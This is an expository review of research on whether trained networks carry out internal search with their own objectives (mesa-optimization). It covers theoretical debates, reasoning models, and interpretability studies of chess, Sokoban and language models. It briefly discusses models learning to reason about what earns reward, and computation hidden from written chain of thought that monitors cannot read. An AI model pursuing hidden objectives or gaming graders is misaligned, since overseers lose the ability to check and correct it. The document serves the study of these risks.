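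Gradient descent trains a network whose computation is fixed in advance. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to find the best approximate answer within these limits. A search uses computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy. For example, a search that spreads through a maze one square per step cannot find an exit 60 squares away in 50 steps. The network might do better by learning what passages leading to exits usually look like.

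Vendrov granted that training favours simple models in some sense, but doubted it was the sense the compression argument relies on. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A network with a hundred different weights of around 0.1 has a sum of about 1, while a network with a single weight of 2 has a sum of 4. The first network is penalized less, although the second takes much less space to write down. Vendrov accepted that weight decay can lead a network to replace memorized answers with a general algorithm, but he thought this happened because the algorithm needed smaller weights.

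Wentworth had a different reason to think that training favours compact programs. If a program needs only a few parameters to have particular values, the rest can vary freely, so many settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to come across one of them. For example, if a network has ten parameters with ten possible values each, a program that fixes two of them leaves 100 million possible settings, while one that fixes eight leaves only 100. Vendrov replied that, if this were right, people should be able to compress a language model like GPT-3 into 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, but they had managed only about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that a network that can vary freely along half the directions in its parameter space is already very easy for training to find. He added that a free direction may involve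 many parameters at once, so people can't remove it just by deleting parameters. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov said that his view would depend on whether this was true.

Another commenter objected that no bundle of heuristics could invent the printing press or the steam engine without a very long process of trial and error. Vendrov thought that humans owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge, than to individual skill at searching. The commenter replied that culture and search could both matter. That seems right, since somebody has to produce the ideas that others imitate.

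Vendrov also allowed exceptions, such as an agent in randomized mazes. It has few shortcuts to learn, so search is relatively efficient, and a preference for simplicity might then favour it. The objection did not cover control systems, which represent a desired outcome and steer towards it, as a thermostat does. Gradient descent might well produce these. If Vendrov was right about search, training could still produce many goal-directed systems that fall outside the 2019 definition.

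### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agreed that generating and testing whole plans is usually too inefficient for training to favour it, but thought that Vendrov's objection applied only to this kind of search. A general-purpose search can use heuristics to skip most options, and it can produce some of these heuristics by relaxing the problem. Because the same heuristics work for many goals, they save running time without adding much to the program's length.

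His other argument was that search is recursive. A route-finder that accepts any destination can call itself to plan part of a longer journey, but a fixed procedure for reaching one city can't. Training that favours compact programs would therefore tend to produce one retargetable search procedure instead of a separate procedure for each kind of subproblem. A commenter added that systems in the real world regularly encounter problems unlike any in their training, and that if failure is fatal, this selects directly for general problem-solving ability.

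Vendrov found much of this convincing. He called the argument from general-purpose heuristics strong, and said it made him substantially more likely to expect training to produce something like A*, despite the computation needed to run it. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it can't simply pass a subproblem back to an earlier layer while it computes one token. He still thought the 2019 paper's compression argument was wrong for the training methods of the time.

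The exchange makes search in trained networks more plausible, but it also changes what counts as search. Wentworth defends a kind of search that can take many different goals and works largely on constraints. Even if training favours this kind of search, the goal might come from a prompt or from another part of the network, and the network might have no fixed mesa-objective of the kind that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

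### Shah's expectation

Shah still expects that powerful systems will mostly not search in the 2019 sense. One of his reasons, close to Vendrov's, is that heuristics take less compute to run and developers will select hard for efficiency. He agrees that efficiency alone doesn't rule out the kind of search Wentworth describes, but he doubts that a trained system would divide neatly into an objective and the machinery for pursuing it. Humans and animals don't seem to divide that way, and he suspects that a messier arrangement is more efficient. Such a system could have broad abilities that carry over to new tasks, but it might have no single objective from which to predict its behaviour on them.

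In one discussion with Shah, a parent described how a child played logic puzzles. At the start of a new game she tried moves at random and backtracked when they failed. With practice she saw the solution sooner, sometimes at once. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, she went back to trial and error. The diversity argument would predict roughly this pattern, with search for unfamiliar problems and heuristics for familiar ones. The example also suggests that a capable system might do both, and in Hubinger's view occasional search is enough to make a system a mesa-optimizer. But Shah's point about objectives would still hold, because the way the child searches for a solution tells us little about what she wants outside the game.

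### Reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have trained language models to use much more computation when they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces the change to OpenAI's o1, which popularized models that reason at length before answering, and to DeepSeek-R1, which followed about four months later. DeepSeek published its training method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. By July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could choose between five or six levels of reasoning effort. The 2019 paper gave the small amount of computation developers spent on running their models as one reason to expect heuristics to dominate, and that reason is now much weaker.

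The extra computation does improve results. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on tasks that could benefit from step-by-step working, including mathematics, navigation, calendar planning and some NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Some recent models keep improving when given more computation than they used in training, which Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls compute extrapolation. For instance, a model that never used more than 50,000 tokens on a problem in training might still do better with 500,000.

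A model that searches should do better with more time to think, since it can examine more options. Universal Planning Networks also planned better when they could adjust their plans more times than usual. But a model can use extra computation without searching. To multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 times 30 is 1,410, that 47 times 6 is 282, and that the sum is 1,692. It needs these intermediate steps, but it never compares two candidate answers. A model is searching if it works out a seating plan by trying an arrangement, finding that two enemies are side by side, and going back to change it. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these uses of computation, so gains from thinking longer are only weak evidence that models search.

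Some people thought the o-series (o1 and its successors) undermined Shah's earlier argument that search was inefficient. Shah replied that he had always expected models to get better results by thinking longer. But he seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace to redirect their search, and he was uncertain about later superintelligent systems. A critic pointed out that changing the prompt or the evaluator can already redirect a model that generates and tests ideas in writing. Shah agreed, but said that if this remained true of superintelligent systems, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about whether what the models did was the kind of search that mattered.

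### What reinforcement learning selects

Search is also easier for training to reach in language models. In the 2019 account, gradient descent might have to assemble a search algorithm before the algorithm brought any benefit. A language model has already been trained on many passages in which people weigh options, reject them and try again. It can imitate this behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward only has to make the behaviour more common. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can train a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that selecting among strategies sometimes contributes more than improving them. The finding is about strategies in general, but if it holds for written search, reachability is a much smaller obstacle than it was for a network that starts from random weights.

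A newer toy model revives the diversity argument for this kind of training. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, examines when a model will come to reason about what earns reward instead of relying on task-specific skills. In the toy model, reinforcement learning makes approaches that earn more reward more common. Each approach improves with use, and progress in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average, and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it can become the dominant approach even if it starts out rare, provided there are enough environments. In the simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of this reasoning multiplied the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

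This resembles the 2019 model, in which tuning for one instance helped only with that instance, while the ability to search helped with all of them. But the newer model is about whether a strategy is general, and search is only one kind of general strategy. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another argued that training could produce a model that plans ahead without treating the reward process as something to influence, or the reverse. A model could learn the rule "do what the grader wants" and apply it everywhere without comparing any plans. Another commenter thought the post should have included how hard each approach is to learn, which the 2019 model accounts for with $f(x)$.

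Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to test such arguments. It introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. If researchers could reliably label a model's outputs as search or not, they could use a framework of this kind to measure whether variety makes search more common. Those measurements would be far better evidence than a conveniently chosen $f(x)$.

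### Written and unwritten computation

Much of what reasoning models gain comes from computation they write out. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without any written reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT). It measured the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, where length is the time a person would need. An earlier study of software tasks found that this length doubled every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, it took about twice as long to double, which means a fourfold rather than a sixteenfold increase over two years. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to reasoning outside a single forward pass.

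Whether this counts as internal search depends on whether the system is the whole run or the computation of one token. The choice matters for predictions about training because the two have different limits. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. Suppose a transformer has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens. Its longest chain of computation could run through up to a million layers in sequence, but no more than 100 of them in a row without passing through the text. Vendrov's objection about a fixed budget therefore still applies to the computation between tokens, but not to the whole run, because the model can do more computation by writing more tokens.

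*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that recent models get better at mathematics, without writing out any reasoning, if the prompt repeats the problem or includes meaningless extra tokens. The tests included 3,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each, and about 900 fairly easy competition problems. The extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. Parallel computation could in principle be used to compare candidates, but evaluating an arithmetic expression doesn't require that. The result therefore shows that models can do extra computation without writing it down, but not that they search.

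Written search has its own weakness because the model must keep track of where each imagined plan has led. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks that require them to track a changing state exactly. On one test, models that relied on written reasoning were right 17–42% of the time, compared with 76–94% when they could use tools. Without tools, accuracy fell to half at a depth of between 19 and 31 steps. A model that loses its place will evaluate the wrong outcome. If a tool does the tracking, or even runs the whole search, the model has less need to learn to do it. Hubinger and colleagues expected the same effect from search that developers build in by hand.

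Newer architectures may shift the balance back towards unwritten computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential reasoning typical of such models. Recurrent depth generally means running the same layers several times before producing an output. If the 100-layer transformer ran all its layers eight times per token, the longest unwritten chain would grow from 100 steps to 800. It would also reuse the same weights on each pass, the condition on which Vendrov accepted Wentworth's argument from recursion. Hidden search is more feasible in such an architecture, and training favours it more, than in the transformers they were arguing about in 2022.

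## What has been found inside trained networks

Since 2024, researchers have opened up several trained networks to look for the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues thought training might produce. A network that clearly fits the 2019 definition should do four things:

- It represents several candidates, such as moves, routes or words.
- It predicts what the candidates would lead to.
- It scores the candidates and chooses by the scores.
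- It has an objective behind those scores that researchers can tell apart from the rest of the network.

The 2019 wording doesn't include predicting consequences, but without that condition an image classifier that compares a thousand label scores might qualify as a mesa-optimizer. The last condition is a strict reading of "explicitly represented", and it matters to anyone who hopes to find and check a network's objective. No study has clearly shown all four conditions in one network, though networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban come close.

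### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model that predicts a feature from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher records the activations of a maze-running network at a junction in each of 1,000 mazes and notes whether the agent later turns left. She then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high when a left turn is coming. If the sum also predicts left turns in new mazes, the activations contain information about the agent's future move. A complicated probe might compute the route itself, so researchers keep probes simple and often run the same test on a network with random weights. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

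To find that out, researchers intervene by changing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed its internal features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses an internal representation of Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

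Researchers also commonly use ablation, which removes an activation or a connection, usually by setting it to zero, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a run on a slightly different input. Interventions can mislead too, because a strong enough one may change behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network picks each move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It learned partly by imitating the results of an earlier version's tree search, but nobody built look-ahead into the network, so it is a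 good test case for the earlier disagreement over whether AlphaZero's network searches internally.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so the researchers could look for signs of future moves on the squares where pieces would land. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, a square that matters only because of this third move.

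For each puzzle, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct first move, where the log odds of a move with probability $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The comparison excluded the altered square and the landing square of the first move, which also matter. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

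The researchers also found a likely path for the information. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and one head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Removing that single connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. If the third move puts a rook on a square, "rook heads" can pass on information about what a rook there would attack. Blocking this in the relevant heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

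This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move, computes some of its consequences and uses them to choose the first move. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also chose difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested directly whether Leela compares alternative lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles with two lines of about equal strength, where Leela gave each first move a probability of around one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. One would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead, though the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single best line. Cruz also found signs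 of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that depth.

It is less clear that all this amounts to one search procedure. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, especially if checkmate follows. Other heads matter more in other positions. But the same head seems to respond to the same pattern whether it comes early or late in a line, which suggests a more general mechanism than memorization. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

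Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but Leela's final output was a different move. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Look-ahead was working much as usual, and probes could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

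The late layers seemed to bias the network towards safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions were checks, captures or sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the activations towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective did not cause the bias, since the tree search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these positions.

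Leela also has a separate output that estimates its chances of winning, but it does not reliably choose the move with the highest estimate. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. So even though this output seems a natural place to find an objective, it does not reliably determine Leela's moves. The CoinRun agent similarly ran past the wall where its critic's estimate peaked. Hubinger and colleagues worried about inner search because they expected its objective to guide what a system does. In Leela, look-ahead is only one influence on the output, and a tendency to play safely can override it.

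### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push may make a level impossible. Three studies examined the same kind of network, a recurrent design from 2019 called DRC. The main version runs its three layers three times before each move, then carries its activations over to the next move. It was trained by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of the game. Even so, it solves more levels if it gets a few idle steps at the start.

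Bush, Chung and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict, from the activations at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They trained a second probe to predict the agent's own movements. Across the whole board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they improved when the network had longer to compute.

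The researchers then rewrote these plans in 200 levels they had built with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use, and to direct the agent towards the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Similar interventions on box routes succeeded in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

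So the plans control what the agent does, but the evidence that the network evaluates them is weaker. In some examples, the network began to build an attractive route that could not work and then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues offered these examples as qualitative evidence and did not measure how the network judged a route.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished a plan, which they defined as a sequence of future actions, from search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Their network clearly had a plan. A probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, and editing the planned direction changed the box's movement as intended 49% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a trial as successful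 if the edit worked for any of the three other directions, since the network often refused pushes that would get a box stuck.

They also found that the agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles, and its plans improved faster while it circled than at comparable moments. The agent had apparently learned to circle to get more computing time.

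The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by their definition. They saw plans change over time but found no two complete plans present at once, and their probe for the value of a plan failed. The network also did not need more idle time on levels where A* has to explore more positions.

A year later, members of the same group reached a different conclusion by reading the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many of the network's channels each stand for a single direction. A channel holds one activation per square, and a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The weights that update these channels extend a route one square at a time in the channel's direction. These weights therefore encode where a push would take the box, which is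 part of a model of the game.

Walls put negative values into the channels. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive in cases taken from 512 levels. This prevented the erasure 85% of the time in channels that hold long-term plans and 49% of the time in channels that hold short-term plans.

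Routes also compete through connections between the channels. In a level with two equally good ways to push a box, both routes were active at first, but each suppressed the other until only the stronger one stayed active. When the researchers cut those connections, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they had trained from different random starting weights.

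The network usually chooses short routes, which the training reward favours by subtracting 0.1 for every step. But it does so because activation spreads at a limited speed, rather than directly because short routes are better. If a route grows by one square at each end per pass, a 7-square route joins up after 4 passes and a 13-square route after 7, so the short one usually suppresses its rival first. When the researchers gave the network a head start on two such routes, with each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one.

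Taufeeque and colleagues regard this network as a real example of an agentic mesa-optimizer, with the route activations acting as a learned value function. It is the best candidate so far, because it builds alternative routes, predicts where pushes lead, abandons routes that fail, and selects among the rest. It is less clear that the network represents its objective explicitly. The same activation represents a route and serves as its score. Targets, walls and the speed of spreading all affect how strong that activation becomes, and no one has identified a part of the network that takes a finished route and calculates how good it is.

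If weights that score options count as an explicitly represented objective, as the 2019 paper's use of TreeQN implies, the network is probably a mesa-optimizer. A stricter reader would want to find the goal inside the network and replace it. The interventions in these studies changed the agent's route but not what counted as success. In the 2024 study, a probe for the next target changed behaviour in only 4.6% of cases. The network can handle targets in new places, but that does not show it could plan for a different kind of goal, such as pushing every box into a corner.

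The 2025 account is also incomplete, since it does not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. DRC's layers match the board square by square, which makes it easy to spread a route across them, so other designs might learn something different.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Language models are harder to study because a researcher can't list the possible plans in advance, as they can in a board game. Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used the copy to form hypotheses, which they tested by intervening on the real model.

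In one task, the model was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model favour "habit" and change earlier words in the line to fit. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the "grab it" couplet, the same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

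The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the others, since it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The model therefore had at least two candidates, and its choice shaped the whole line. But Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it predicted how a line ending in "habit" would turn out, or that it scored the two words by a common test. The sound of "it" may simply have activated several rhyming words, and the model may have used the most strongly activated one. The researchers could also change the rhyme scheme separately from the planned word, so the criterion is partly separable. But the model seems to use the criterion to generate candidates rather than to evaluate them. The criterion also comes from the poem, so it is closer to an objective a user supplies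 than to one the model carries from task to task.

The same model does other things without any sign of search. To add 36 and 59, it combines a rough estimate of the sum with a memorized table for the final digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's description of how it chose an output is therefore poor evidence that it searched.

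Results on other language models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku, and finds across many models that steering the activations can change a rhyme or the answer to a question. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and larger models gave a clearer signal. But when they patched the activations, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 relied on this signal.

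These findings may be compatible. Steering shows that a model can respond to an added signal, while patching better tests whether the model depends on the signal it already has. If they are compatible, many models may carry information about a future rhyme without using it much.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. A model counts as planning only if one internal representation causes both the planned word and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before the word, and removing the feature changes the output. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Meeting this standard does not show that a model searches, because the model could prepare for one word without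 considering any others.

### Gradient steps inside a transformer

Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" for a different kind of process, in which a transformer fits a small model $\Phi$ to the sequence so far. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights could do this by gradient descent, then looked for signs that trained transformers did.

One sign was that the first layer combined neighbouring items. The theory predicts that an early layer will do this, because the network has to compare each item with the one before it to improve $\Phi$, but the items arrive separately. A probe of the first layer's output at the 50th item could recover the 49th almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for items further back. In tasks where each item revealed only part of the underlying state, the layer stored several earlier items, which would help to fill in the missing information.

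Joining neighbours would also help other methods of prediction, so this result alone does not show that the transformers use gradient descent. But von Oswald and colleagues also report that, across a range of such tasks, the process in trained transformers corresponds to gradient-based optimization of the squared error.

One objection is that a network fixed to a single loss can't search for solutions to whatever objective it is given. Suppose the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 4. The value of $\Phi$ with the lowest squared error is 2, so the network should predict 8 next. The value with the lowest total absolute error is 1, which would make the prediction 4. The network receives only the sequence, so no one can ask it for the second answer. This counts against calling it general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, but it is not a good objection under the 2019 definition, which allows a fixed objective.

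The other objection is that the process only affects a prediction and steers nothing in the world. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that fitting a line to data in this way isn't agentic behaviour. This objection doesn't conflict with the literal definition, but it is a strong reason not to treat the result as evidence for the danger that Hubinger and colleagues described.

The match with the definition is also looser than the shared name suggests. In the one-layer construction, the network computes the error of its starting value of $\Phi$ on each past item and uses these errors to move $\Phi$ in the direction that reduces the loss. It never sums the squared errors into a total loss, so it never scores a candidate. The loss is implicit in the weights that perform the update, with no separate part that a researcher could remove and replace.

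### The evidence compared

In the table, "not tested" means the researchers did not investigate it directly. "Not found" means they looked for it without success, and "absent" means the mechanism they described works without it. The verdicts are judgements based on the published experiments, because most of these researchers were not testing the 2019 definition. The table omits the later rhyme studies because they mainly concern whether a model uses a planned word, rather than how it chooses one.

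| Study and network | Several candidates | Consequences predicted | Candidates scored | Separable objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues: Leela | Not tested | Shown, along one line of play | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz: Leela | Shown for two lines, unless this is pattern matching | Some evidence, up to the seventh move | Suggested by shifts between the two lines | Not tested |
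| Sandmann and colleagues: Leela | Not tested within the look-ahead | Shown, but late layers can override the result | Not tested within the look-ahead | Not tested |
| Bush and colleagues: Sokoban | Suggested by examples | Shown for the current plan | Suggested by examples | Not tested |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024): Sokoban | Not found at the same time | Shown for the current plan | Not found | Not tested, except that a probe for the next target had little effect |
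| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025): Sokoban | Shown | Shown in part | Shown in part: the stronger route wins, but strength does not measure length | Doubtful: targets and walls supply values, but no separate part judges routes |
| Lindsey and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Haiku | Shown in some poems | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: the rhyme scheme can be changed separately |
| von Oswald and colleagues: small transformers | Only one after another | Only as predictions of items in the sequence | Absent in the one-layer construction | Absent in the one-layer construction |
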